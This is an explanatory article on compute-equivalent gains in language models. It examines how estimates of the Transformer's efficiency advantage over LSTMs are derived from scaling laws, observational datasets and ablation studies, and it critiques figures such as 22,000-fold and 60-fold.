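# How much compute the Transformer and other architectural changes are worth

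## What a compute-equivalent gain measures

Developers improve language models by using more computation for training and by finding methods that get more out of each unit of computation. A compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement in method as an equivalent increase in computation. If an older network design needs ten times as much computation as a newer one to reach the same performance, the newer design has a compute-equivalent gain of ten.

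The best-known change of method in language modelling is the Transformer, a network design that a team mostly at Google published in 2017. It displaced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, and nearly every large language model since has used it. Estimates of the compute-equivalent gain from the switch range from under tenfold to several hundredfold, partly because the definition doesn't specify how much compute to use in the comparison.

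### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The operations are additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers, hence the abbreviation FLOP. For most language models a short rule gives the count well enough:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training, repeats included.

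*Estimation*, the research organisation Epoch AI's guide to how it fills in its database of AI models, explains the factor of six. In the forward pass, when the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much compute, adding about 4 FLOP for a total of six. For example, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. This is close to the 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP the paper reports for Gopher, the larger model whose compute budget Chinchilla was meant to match.

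The rule is an approximation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives it without counting the parameters that turn tokens into vectors or the part of the Transformer's compute that grows with the length of the text. These omissions matter little in large models with short texts, but more in small models. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the parameters, N should count only the active ones. Epoch AI also limits the two-to-one ratio of backward to forward compute to non-recurrent networks, which excludes the LSTM.

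Estimates of the compute used in the same training run can differ. For the larger of the two original Transformers, Epoch AI estimates about 7 × 10^18 FLOP by adding up the operations in each layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the design, lists 2.3 × 10^19. The two figures differ by a factor of about three, which is larger than many of the gains that researchers have tried to measure.

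### Loss and its power law

The usual measure of performance is the loss, and a lower loss is better. At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions. At a loss of 3 nats, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 5 per cent (e^−3), and at 2 nats about 14 per cent.

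No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss that would remain for a perfect model is the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) identifies the irreducible loss with the entropy of the data, meaning its inherent unpredictability, and the reducible loss with the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. On this reading, the irreducible loss is a property of the text and should be the same for every model, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) also notes. It changes when the text changes. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fits a value of 1.84 nats for FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and 1.69 for FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered version.

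Researchers don't observe the floor directly. They infer it by extending a curve through models that are all above it. In 2020, Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate for language.

Above the floor, the loss falls with compute in a regular way, which researchers call a scaling law:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss, E the irreducible loss, A a constant, and α the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without E, but noted that the curve would have to flatten before reaching zero. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E plus two terms, one that shrinks with parameters as N^(−0.34) and one that shrinks with training tokens as D^(−0.28). If a developer splits every budget between parameters and tokens in the best proportion, both terms shrink as C^(−0.154), and the formula reduces to the simple one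 above. The simple law therefore assumes that the developer splits the budget well. A bad split wastes compute, so a better rule for splitting also counts as an improvement in method.

Because these exponents are so small, a modest improvement in loss can be equivalent to a large multiple of compute. With α = 0.1, halving the reducible loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the compute. A new method that cuts the reducible loss by just 10 per cent is worth a factor of nearly three, since (1/0.9)^10 is about 2.9. Errors are magnified in the same way, so a 2 per cent error in the reducible loss becomes a 22 per cent error in the gain.

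### How an LSTM and a Transformer process text

An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and carries a state of fixed size from each token to the next. Three gates control the state. The input gate sets how much of the new token enters, the forget gate how much of the old content stays, and the output gate how much of the result the network uses for its prediction. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), LSTMs date from 1997 and dominated sequence learning from 2011 until Transformers began to replace them in 2017. *xLSTM* (2024), an attempt to revive the design, lists three weaknesses of the LSTM. The network has to compress whatever it may need later into the state, has trouble revising what it has stored, and cannot start on one token before it has finished the previous one.

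A Transformer uses attention instead of a running state. At each position, it compares the current token with every token up to that point and takes a weighted average of the information they carry, with the weights set by the comparison. Information from 500 tokens back arrives in one step, whereas a recurrent network would have to preserve it through 500 updates. During training, the Transformer can also process all the positions of a text at the same time, which Vaswani and colleagues presented as one of its main advantages. This does not reduce the number of operations, so a gain measured in FLOP does not include the benefit, however much it helped developers keep thousands of chips busy.

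### From a single number to a function

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "compute-equivalent gain" (CEG) and applied it to improvements made after the main training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT FutureTech research group, turned the number into a function of the compute budget. A model is trained with the old method, called the reference algorithm, on a budget C. The new method reaches the same performance on a smaller budget, written C/f(C). Here f is the CEG function, and its value at a particular budget is a CEG multiplier.

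If both methods follow a scaling law with the same floor E, setting the two losses equal and solving gives

f(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_new) · C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

When the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so f is constant and the change is scale-invariant. When the new method has the larger exponent, f grows with C and the change is scale-dependent.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the loss floor is 2 nats and the old method, with a scaling exponent of 0.1, reaches a loss of 5.00 with 10^15 FLOP. New method P has the same exponent, while new method S has an exponent of 0.125. Both reach 5.00 with 10^14 FLOP, so an experimenter with a small compute budget would see no difference between them.

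| Old method's budget (FLOP) | Loss reached | Budget for P | Gain of P | Budget for S | Gain of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 5.00 | 10^14 | 10 | 10^14 | 10 |
| 10^20 | 2.95 | 10^19 | 10 | 10^18 | 100 |
| 10^25 | 2.30 | 10^24 | 10 | 10^22 | 1,000 |

When reducible loss is plotted against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes, each method is a straight line, and the gain is the horizontal distance between two lines. P's line is parallel to the old method's, so the same multiplier describes its gain at every budget. S's line is steeper, so its gain grows with compute and no single multiplier describes it. The lines for S and the old method cross at 10^10 FLOP, and S is the worse choice below that budget. The invented exponents are similar in size to those fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, which were 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers.

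If S has a steeper curve than the old method, "the gain at 10^18 FLOP" is ambiguous, because the budget could be either method's. Davidson and colleagues start from the new method's budget. A run of S on 10^18 FLOP matches a run of the old method on 10^20, so the gain is 100. Gundlach and colleagues start from the old method's budget, which makes the gain, f(10^18), about 40. The two conventions agree when the curves are parallel.

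Epoch AI's newsletter defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain. It is the budget that the old method would have needed. A run of S on 10^18 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^20 FLOP. If a laboratory adopts S and over some years raises its budget from 10^14 to 10^18 FLOP, a factor of 10,000, its effective compute rises from 10^15 to 10^20 FLOP, a factor of 100,000. An observer who divides the second factor by the first will conclude that the laboratory's methods improved tenfold, even though it used S the whole time.

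The scaling laws above level off at the same loss, but an older method may level off at a higher loss than the newer one can reach. No amount of compute will then close the gap, and Gundlach and colleagues leave the function undefined at targets the older method cannot reach. Even when the older method can reach the target, the gain may mostly reflect how close the target is to the loss where that method levels off. Suppose the old method in the example levelled off at 2.5 nats instead of 2. To reach 2.6 it would need about 10^29 FLOP, against some 4 × 10^19 for S, which is a gain of more than two billion.

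### A first measurement: matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made a simple measurement of this kind for image recognition three years before the term existed. Their target was the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. The version they trained had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, until each matched that score. They then calculated the training compute for each network by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes.

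AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion, according to figures from its developers. The required compute fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. Most of the saving came from fewer passes.

A fixed target has two advantages. Every network in the comparison reached 79.1 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on a fitted curve or extrapolation. A fixed target also allows progress in methods to be measured in the same unit as progress in hardware. Hernandez and Brown note that Moore's law in its original form would have made computation 11 times cheaper over the same period.

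The weakness shows up in Hernandez and Brown's own data. VGG-11, a later and larger network, needed about 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so by this measure it was a step backwards. Yet when they trained it to the end, it reached 86.8 per cent, which AlexNet never did. A target set at the oldest network's accuracy favours designs that need little compute to get there and leaves out any higher accuracy they can reach. They also made a rougher check at a higher target, ResNet-50's 92.9 per cent, and found a similar pace, with the compute needed halving every 17 months.

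The figure of 44 also depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had come within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its creators had stopped there, the same calculation would have given 30. A smoother schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) often raised the measured efficiency of the later networks by a factor of two to four, without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

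The figure of 44 leaves out AlexNet's own contribution, because the count starts only once a network has reached the target. Hernandez and Brown regard this as the main reason the figure may strongly understate progress. Including AlexNet's contribution would mean estimating how much someone would have had to scale up 2011 methods to match it, and nobody ran that experiment. For such cases they recommend studying the whole curve of performance against compute, an approach later formalised as the CEG function.

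The same method gave two early multipliers for the Transformer when applied to machine translation. Seq2Seq, a recurrent translation system from 2014, took 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The smaller of the original Transformers used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP in total and matched Seq2Seq's quality on English-to-French about a fifth of the way through its training, a gain of 61. Against GNMT, Google's stronger recurrent system from 2016, the gain was 9. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things because each uses a different older system and a different quality target. Neither shows whether the advantage would grow or shrink with a larger compute budget.

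That gap matters for Hernandez and Brown's most ambitious estimate, that the effective compute of the largest training runs rose 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in actual compute by the 25-fold gain that image networks had achieved by 2018. They rightly label this part of their work as more speculative, because it takes a gain measured at the small budget needed to match AlexNet and applies it to runs that were orders of magnitude larger and in other fields. Moving from small to large budgets introduces no error if the curves are parallel, but if the newer methods have steeper curves, 25 is too low.

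### Three routes to an estimate

Researchers have estimated compute-equivalent gains for language models in three ways. The first is to collect the date, training compute and performance of published models, then fit a statistical model that separates the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Such a dataset can extend to very large budgets, but the models in it differ in many respects at once. The second, called an ablation, is to remove or revert a single component of a working model, retrain it and measure how much extra compute it needs to match the original. This isolates the component's effect, usually at one small budget. The third is to train the rival designs side by side at many sizes and fit a scaling law to each. This is the most direct way to find out whether their scaling curves are parallel, but training so many models is expensive, which has so far limited it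 to budgets far below those of commercial models.

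## Estimating the gain from published models

Hernandez and Brown had to retrain each image network in their comparison. Published papers provide evidence without retraining, since hundreds of them report a language model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and its score on a standard test.

Erdil and Besiroglu developed a method for using such evidence for image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied it to language in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). According to the 2024 paper, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula inspired by scaling laws to image-recognition results and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 9 months, compared with the 16 months Hernandez and Brown had found. They attributed 25 to 70 per cent of the improvement to better algorithms, 30 to 55 per cent to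 more compute, and 10 to 30 per cent to more data.

### The dataset

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 language models from 226 papers and ran the tests themselves for 25 models. About 231 models, from 2012 to 2023, had all four facts they needed: test score, publication date, number of parameters and training set size. One paper had supplied 14 models, and similar models from the same team are not independent evidence, so the main analysis used at most three models from any one paper.

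The scores come from three standard text collections: Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. The last two consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set. Papers usually report perplexity, which is e^L for a loss of L nats, so a loss of 3 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 20.

The first version of the paper dates from March 2024. For the second, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues rechecked the data and corrected errors. The corrections changed several estimates, including the one for the Transformer.

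### A scaling law with a time trend

The method starts from the two-term formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

D is the size of the training set in tokens, and a and b are exponents. Ho and colleagues then assume that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and that both supplements grow exponentially with time:

N_eff = N·e^(g_N·t)

D_eff = D·e^(g_D·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. If g_D is 0.9, a model from 2021 gets as much out of one million tokens as a model from 2020 got out of 2.5 million. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives the formula that they fit:

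L = E + A/N_eff^a + B/D_eff^b

Since compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D when actual compute stays the same, and so doubles every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years.

In the first version, the fitted exponents are 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data. Each year, the parameter term falls by 0.4 per cent and the data term by 3.6 per cent. Dividing each decline by its exponent gives g_N = 0.004/0.068, or about 0.06, and g_D = 0.036/0.040, or 0.90. Their sum is 0.96 a year, which gives a doubling time of a little under nine months.

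By the point estimates, nearly all the progress was in the use of data, but the evidence for that split is weak. The 95 per cent interval for each yearly decline includes zero, and dividing the progress differently between the two terms fits about as well. The method also cannot distinguish better use of data from better data.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the formula. They tested each variant by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the formula to the rest and checking how well it predicted the omitted model. The variant they preferred has separate constants A and B for each of the three benchmarks but the same exponents and time trends for all of them. It omits the irreducible loss because there was not enough data to estimate it reliably. Its predictions for the omitted models had an R² of about 0.91, so they explained roughly nine tenths of the variation.

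They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew 100 new samples of models from the dataset with replacement, so that some models appeared more than once and others not at all, and refitted the formula to each sample. The median doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

A bootstrap shows how much the answer depends on which models happened to be in the dataset, but it does not cover choices such as the definition of D. Ho and colleagues count each training text once, even if the model passes through it many times, and some of the papers report between 100 and 1,000 passes. For such a model, 6ND is far below the compute used in training. When the researchers counted every token the model processed and dropped models with an unknown number of passes, the median doubling time fell to 3.5 months and the interval widened to between 1.4 and 20.9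 months.

### Where the 22,000 comes from

The paper's best-known number is an extrapolation of these doubling times. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. They start in 2014 because the earliest model in the dataset with known training compute dates from that year. A factor of 22,000 is 14.4 doublings. The median doubling time in the first version is 7.8 months, pooled across the ten best-performing variants, so 14.4 doublings take 9.4 years. The median in the second version is 7.5 months, pooled across a wider set of variants, which gives nine years.

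Gundlach and colleagues, who later tried to account for the figure one change at a time, say it covers 2012 to 2023, with a doubling time of eight months. Those dates don't fit the total, because doubling every eight months for eleven years would give a gain of about 93,000 times.

Small differences in the doubling time compound over nine years:

| Estimate by Ho and colleagues | Doubling time (months) | Gain over nine years |
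|---|---|---|
| First version, preferred formula, fast end of 95% interval | 4.5 | 17 million |
| Second version, preferred formula | 6.1 | 210,000 |
| Second version, pooled variants | 7.5 | 22,000 |
| First version, pooled variants | 7.8 | 15,000 |
| First version, preferred formula | 8.4 | 7,400 |
| First version, preferred formula, slow end of 95% interval | 14.3 | 190 |

The gains follow by arithmetic from the doubling times the paper gives. The estimates of 7,400 and 210,000 differ only because of a round of data corrections. The 22,000 figure is a reasonable central value, but this dataset leaves the gain uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

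Ho and colleagues note that no pair of models in their data shows a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. This doesn't surprise them, because early researchers probably didn't train language models with very large amounts of compute, but they accept that it makes the extrapolation less reliable. They also warn that the extrapolation ignores scale dependence, since some recent methods may bring little or no benefit to small models.

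Ho and colleagues also made a rougher check that needs no scaling law. They picked a well-known model and looked for later ones that reached about the same loss with less compute. With the corrected data, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 11.7 months, and for a model called ALiBi it halved every 16.6 months. Over nine years, these rates would cut the compute needed by factors of about 600 and 90. Ho and colleagues don't rely on these estimates because the comparisons cover only a few years and a handful of models, and because the halving time in the first version ranged from 5.9 to 14.9 months depending on the model to match.

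### Adding a term for the Transformer

So far the formula contains no architecture at all. To measure the Transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues multiply the loss of every Transformer in the dataset by a common factor:

L = σ(γ)·(A/N_eff^a + B/D_eff^b) for Transformers

L = A/N_eff^a + B/D_eff^b for all other models

The function σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)) turns any number γ into a factor between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues chose it to make the fitting more stable. It also means that the formula will always show Transformers as better, whatever the data.

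They fitted this version to 103 Transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent networks such as LSTMs. In the first version of the paper, using a Transformer lowers the reducible loss by 4.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.0 to 7.0 per cent. To turn this into a compute-equivalent gain, they calculated the loss of a Transformer and of another model with the same N and D, then worked out how far they could shrink the Transformer's N and D before it lost its advantage. The median gain over 100 bootstrap samples was 7.2, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

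A loss reduction of under 5 per cent can be worth a sevenfold increase in compute because the fitted exponents are small. With the Transformer term included, they are 0.079 for parameters and 0.029 for data. If developers split their compute well between the two, loss falls with compute as C^(−0.021). Multiplying the loss by 0.954 is then equivalent to multiplying compute by (1/0.954)^(1/0.021), or about 9, which is close to the bootstrap median. The small exponents also make the estimated gain sensitive to small errors, which explains the long upper tail of the interval.

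Ho and colleagues compare the result with their total for all methods. Successive gains multiply, so their logarithms add, and the Transformer's share is

log(7)/log(20,000) ≈ 0.20

or about 20 per cent of nine years' progress. That is nearly two years' worth. The doubling time gives the same answer, since a factor of 7.2 is 2.8 doublings and 2.8 doublings at 8.4 months each take two years.

With the corrected data, the gain rises to 9.6 (90 per cent interval 4.3 to 34.5) and the share rises to 23 per cent. The second version's summary still gives the old range of 3 to 46.

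These gains are for a budget of 10^25 FLOP. About 80 per cent of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, so the estimate is for a budget a thousand times the top of that range. At 10^22 FLOP the first version gives a gain of 6.6 instead of 7.2. The formula gives Transformers and other models the same exponents, which almost rules out a gain that grows strongly with compute. The small difference between the two figures is therefore not evidence that the Transformer's advantage is the same at every scale.

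### The source of the 60-fold figure

Gundlach and colleagues compare their estimate of a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute budgets with a 60-fold gain that they say Ho and colleagues attribute to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Neither version of Ho and colleagues' paper reports 60 as its own result. The two versions' central estimates are 7.2 and 9.6 at 10^25 FLOP, and 6.6 and 8.4 at 10^22 FLOP. Some alternative formulas in the appendices give much larger gains, but these appear only as points on a chart.

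The 60 most likely comes from a sentence in the section on the Transformer, which is the same in both versions. It cites Hernandez and Brown's finding that a Transformer matched the translation system Seq2Seq with 61 times less compute as an example of a compute-equivalent gain. If that is the source, Gundlach and colleagues' 77 agrees with a measurement on English-to-French translation and is about ten times Ho and colleagues' estimate for language modelling.

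The two numbers also measure different things. The 61 includes everything else that improved in the three years between Seq2Seq and the Transformer, while the 7.2 compares a Transformer with another model of the same date, because the time trend already accounts for general progress. Three years of doubling every 8.4 months is a factor of about 20, and multiplying by 7.2 gives 140, compared with 61. For GNMT, from 2016, one year of progress and the Transformer term give about 19, where Hernandez and Brown measured 9. Both estimates are a little more than twice the measured value, which is reasonably close for a model of English text applied to translation.

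### When developers choose their own budgets

The formula falsely assumes that effective parameters and effective data depend on the date but not on the developer, which would mean that everyone training a model in 2021 had equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than academic researchers.

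Such differences are probably related to the size of the training run, because developers usually have some idea of how good their methods are, for example from small experiments, before they decide how much to spend. If the differences were unrelated to size, they would only add scatter.

Whitfill works out the consequences for a simplified case with no irreducible loss and a model so large that only the data term matters. The logarithm of the loss is then

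ln L = ln B − b·ln D − b·g·t − b·ε

where g is the true yearly rate of progress and ε measures how far a developer's methods are ahead of the average for that date. Ho and colleagues' formula has no ε. If ε varies with D, part of its effect ends up in the estimate of b, and the error carries over to g.

The size of the error depends on two further quantities. Let s be the yearly growth in ln D, and let k be the typical change in ε that accompanies a one-unit rise in ln D among developers at the same date. Whitfill's result then rearranges to

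b_est = b·(1 + k)

g_est + s = (g + s)/(1 + k)

When k is positive, developers with more data also have better methods. The estimate attributes both effects to data, so the estimated rate of progress is too low. When k is negative, the estimated rate is too high. Whitfill finds both cases plausible. A firm with strong data engineering may also be good at algorithms, which makes k positive. But a firm whose methods already put it in the lead has less reason to pay for a larger training run, which makes k negative.

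To see how much this could matter, Whitfill generated artificial losses using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data, with the true rate of progress set at 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. Whitfill cautions that these figures depend on how much the developers' methods are assumed to differ.

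Whitfill also roughly estimates the real bias. In experiments that hold the method fixed, the data exponent b is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. Since b is in the denominator of the rate of progress, Whitfill suggests as a first pass that Ho and colleagues overstate that rate by a factor of about nine.

Gundlach and colleagues cite this as an argument that the estimated progress may be about an order of magnitude too high. The factor of nine applies to the yearly rate, which is in the exponent, so dividing the rate by nine would cut the total from 22,000 to about 3, whereas dividing the total itself by nine would give about 2,400. A total of 3 is hard to believe when the Transformer alone gave a ninefold gain over GNMT in translation.

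So large a correction is also hard to reconcile with Whitfill's own equations. The simulated results imply that s is about 0.95, which means that training sets in the data grew roughly 2.6-fold a year. If selection explained the whole gap between 0.37 and 0.04, then 1 + k would be 0.11. An estimated rate of 0.90 would then correspond to a true rate of 0.11 × (0.90 + 0.95) − 0.95, or about −0.75, and methods would have lost more than half their efficiency each year. The first-pass estimate avoids this result because it corrects b but not the yearly decline in the loss, although selection distorts both.

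Most of the gap between the exponents must therefore have other causes. One, which Ho and colleagues had already suggested, is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where the steeper and flatter scaling laws fitted by earlier researchers are hard to tell apart. Another possible cause is that their formula leaves out the irreducible loss. An exponent of 0.37 describes how fast the loss falls towards a floor, and fitting the same curve with a floor of zero gives a much smaller exponent. Ho and colleagues give this explanation little weight because adding a floor to their formula barely changed the exponents. But the floor they estimated for WikiText-103 was zero nats, while estimates for other English text were between 1.7 and 1.9. This suggests that their data could not locate the floor, so the explanation remains possible.

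But selection can matter even if it explains only part of the gap. With k at −0.25, a true rate of 0.44 would look like 0.90. Halving the rate over the same period reduces the estimated gain from 22,000 to about 150.

One reason to suspect a negative k is that many early models in the dataset learned only from the benchmark's own training text, which is small but closely resembles the test. Later models mostly learned from large general collections, where the average token is less relevant to the test. Models with a small D therefore do unusually well for the amount of data they saw. Ho and colleagues expect the effect to be minor. When they restricted the corrected dataset to models that had seen a benchmark's training text but not its test text, the doubling time was 5.7 months, close to the original 6.1. This is only a partial check, because the restriction doesn't separate models that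 saw only this text from models that saw it as part of a much larger collection.

### Separating architecture, date and scale

The Transformer estimate has a further problem, because Transformers tend to be both newer and larger than the models they replaced. An extreme, invented case shows why this matters. Suppose every non-Transformer in a dataset dates from 2016, used 10^18 FLOP and reached a loss of 4 nats, and every Transformer dates from 2020, used 10^21 FLOP and reached 3 nats. With no irreducible loss, the gain left over after allowing for the larger budget depends entirely on the scaling exponent:

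| Assumed scaling exponent | Gain left for better methods |
|---|---|
| 0.042 | about 1 |
| 0.030 | 15 |
| 0.020 | 1,800 |

All three rows fit the data perfectly. Even if we knew the exponent was, say, 0.030, the 15-fold gain could be due to the Transformer, four years of other improvements at nearly one doubling a year, or any mixture of the two.

The real dataset isn't this bad, since it includes small Transformers and some non-Transformers from after 2017. Only these overlapping cases make it possible to separate the effects of architecture, date and scale, and there don't seem to be enough of them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers introduced better algorithms and larger scale at the same time, and that data from before 2017 is sparse. When they excluded the Transformers to estimate how fast other designs had improved, the 95 per cent interval for the doubling time was −30.6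 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that methods were getting worse, so we can't tell from the 127 non-Transformers alone whether there was any progress.

Their breakdown of individual comparisons raises the same difficulty. It uses Shapley values to split the improvement between two models into parts due to size, data and efficiency, averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could have changed. Between an LSTM from 2016 and a Transformer from 2018, the first version attributes 79 per cent of the improvement to more parameters and about 21 per cent to greater efficiency. A somewhat different exponent would shift much of the improvement from one factor to the other.

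The Transformer's estimated gain can also include the effects of changes in testing practice that happened around the same time. Ho and colleagues report that splitting text into pieces of words instead of whole words cut one LSTM's perplexity by about 30 per cent, and they warn that this switch may exaggerate the progress made around the time of the first GPT models. At a loss of 3 nats, a 30 per cent cut in perplexity lowers the loss by 0.36 nats, while the Transformer's measured advantage is about 0.14 nats. They also report that differences in preparing the test text can change perplexity by about 10 per cent. With an exponent of 0.021, that is equivalent to a fivefold change in compute.

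Ho and colleagues reply that their time trend lowers perplexity by about 10 per cent a year, which is more than annual changes in testing could plausibly explain. Allowing for vocabulary size also left the doubling time almost unchanged, at 8.0 months. Both points support the time trend, but they give less support to the Transformer term, which a single change in practice around 2018 could distort. Ho and colleagues also did not control for how much text a model can use when it predicts a token, and they note that longer texts may favour Transformers.

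The dataset contains weak evidence that the Transformer's advantage varies with scale. One of the alternative formulas gives Transformers and other models separate exponents. In the first version of the paper, it predicted models left out of the fit slightly worse than the preferred formula did. With the corrected data, it predicts them better at every setting tried, with a mean squared error of 0.044 to 0.045 compared with 0.047 to 0.048, although the text of the second version still describes the preferred formula as the best. The difference is small, and a better fit does not show that the Transformer has the larger exponent.

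Ho and colleagues think experiments are better suited than their own method to measuring a specific innovation. Whitfill also recommends experiments, because in them the researcher, not the developer, decides what budget each method gets.

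## Removing one component at a time

An ablation changes one component of a working model and leaves everything else the same, so differences in date, data or developer skill can't be mistaken for the component's effect, as they can in a dataset of published models.

### From a loss threshold to a multiplier

Gundlach and colleagues trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters on web text, using 20 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, such a run takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, and Chinchilla's took nearly 400 million times as much. They changed one component at a time and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats.

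Each variant also needs its own learning rate, because a rate that suits one design may be poor for another. Without retuning, poorer performance caused by a bad rate would look like a weakness of the component. Gundlach and colleagues tried three rates per variant and searched further if the best one wasn't their default.

Gundlach and colleagues compared the variants at a loss of 5.3 nats because it was the lowest that every variant reached. This is a high loss, at which the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.5 per cent. The choice of threshold doesn't matter if a component's gain is scale-invariant, and they argue that the gains from the components they tested roughly are.

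| Change | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block instead of after it | Keeps the numbers passing between layers in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Decides how far to adjust each parameter at each step | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal positions | Tells the model where each token stands in the text | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Supplies the non-linear step inside each layer | 1.17 |
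| Cosine, linear or inverse-square-root learning-rate schedule | Raises and lowers the learning rate during training | Under 1.05 |

No single change reaches a factor of two. Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization, adds another 9 per cent.

### Why the gains don't multiply

If the components worked independently, their gains would multiply. To check, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer", with the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule returned to roughly their 2017 forms. The four individual gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM. The gain would be 21.7 if the individual gains multiplied, but they measured 7.9.

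They suggest an explanation by analogy with cars. If a mechanic puts a Model T engine into a modern car, the car may run worse than the original Model T did, because its other parts were built for a different engine. The test would then exaggerate how much of the progress in cars came from engines. A similar mismatch occurs with optimizers. Adam makes Transformers more efficient, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

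Suppose, for example, that undoing change A doubles the compute a model needs, undoing change B also doubles it, and undoing both multiplies it by 2.5. Multiplying the two separate ablation results gives a combined gain of 4, which overstates the true gain of 2.5. A researcher who instead starts from the old model and adds A or B alone will find a gain of only 1.25 for each. Multiplying those gives about 1.6, which understates the true gain.

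The LSTM comparison adds little independent evidence for this effect. The step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer accounts for a gain of 6.1 in the predicted total (21.7 / 3.55) and 5.9 in the measured total (7.9 / 1.33). Because these gains are nearly equal, almost all of the shortfall comes from the four later changes, which the first comparison had already covered.

A footnote in the paper makes the size of the shortfall less certain. Gundlach and colleagues read the combined gains off scaling laws fitted to models of many sizes. Reading them off individual training curves gives different results:

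| Comparison | Product of separate gains | Measured from scaling fits | Measured from training curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro to modern Transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 | 2.7 |
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

The separate gains appear to come from training curves at a single model size, so 2.7 is a fairer figure than 1.33 to compare with the 3.55 predicted by multiplying them. On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain from the four changes is then 78 per cent of the prediction rather than 22 per cent, so the interaction is much weaker but still present.

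The choice of method matters even more for the switch from the LSTM to the early Transformer. At a loss of 5.3 nats, the estimated gain is 5.9 using the scaling fits but 2.2 (5.9 divided by 2.7) using the training curves.

### Adding components to a plain model

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added components to a simple baseline instead of removing them. The team, from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, wanted to know whether AI would keep improving if governments restricted access to advanced chips. They called an advance compute-independent if it brings similar gains with little compute and with a lot, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm at a small scale but brings large gains at a bigger one. These classes correspond roughly to scale-invariant and scale-dependent changes, but a gain that shrinks with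 scale fits neither of the team's classes.

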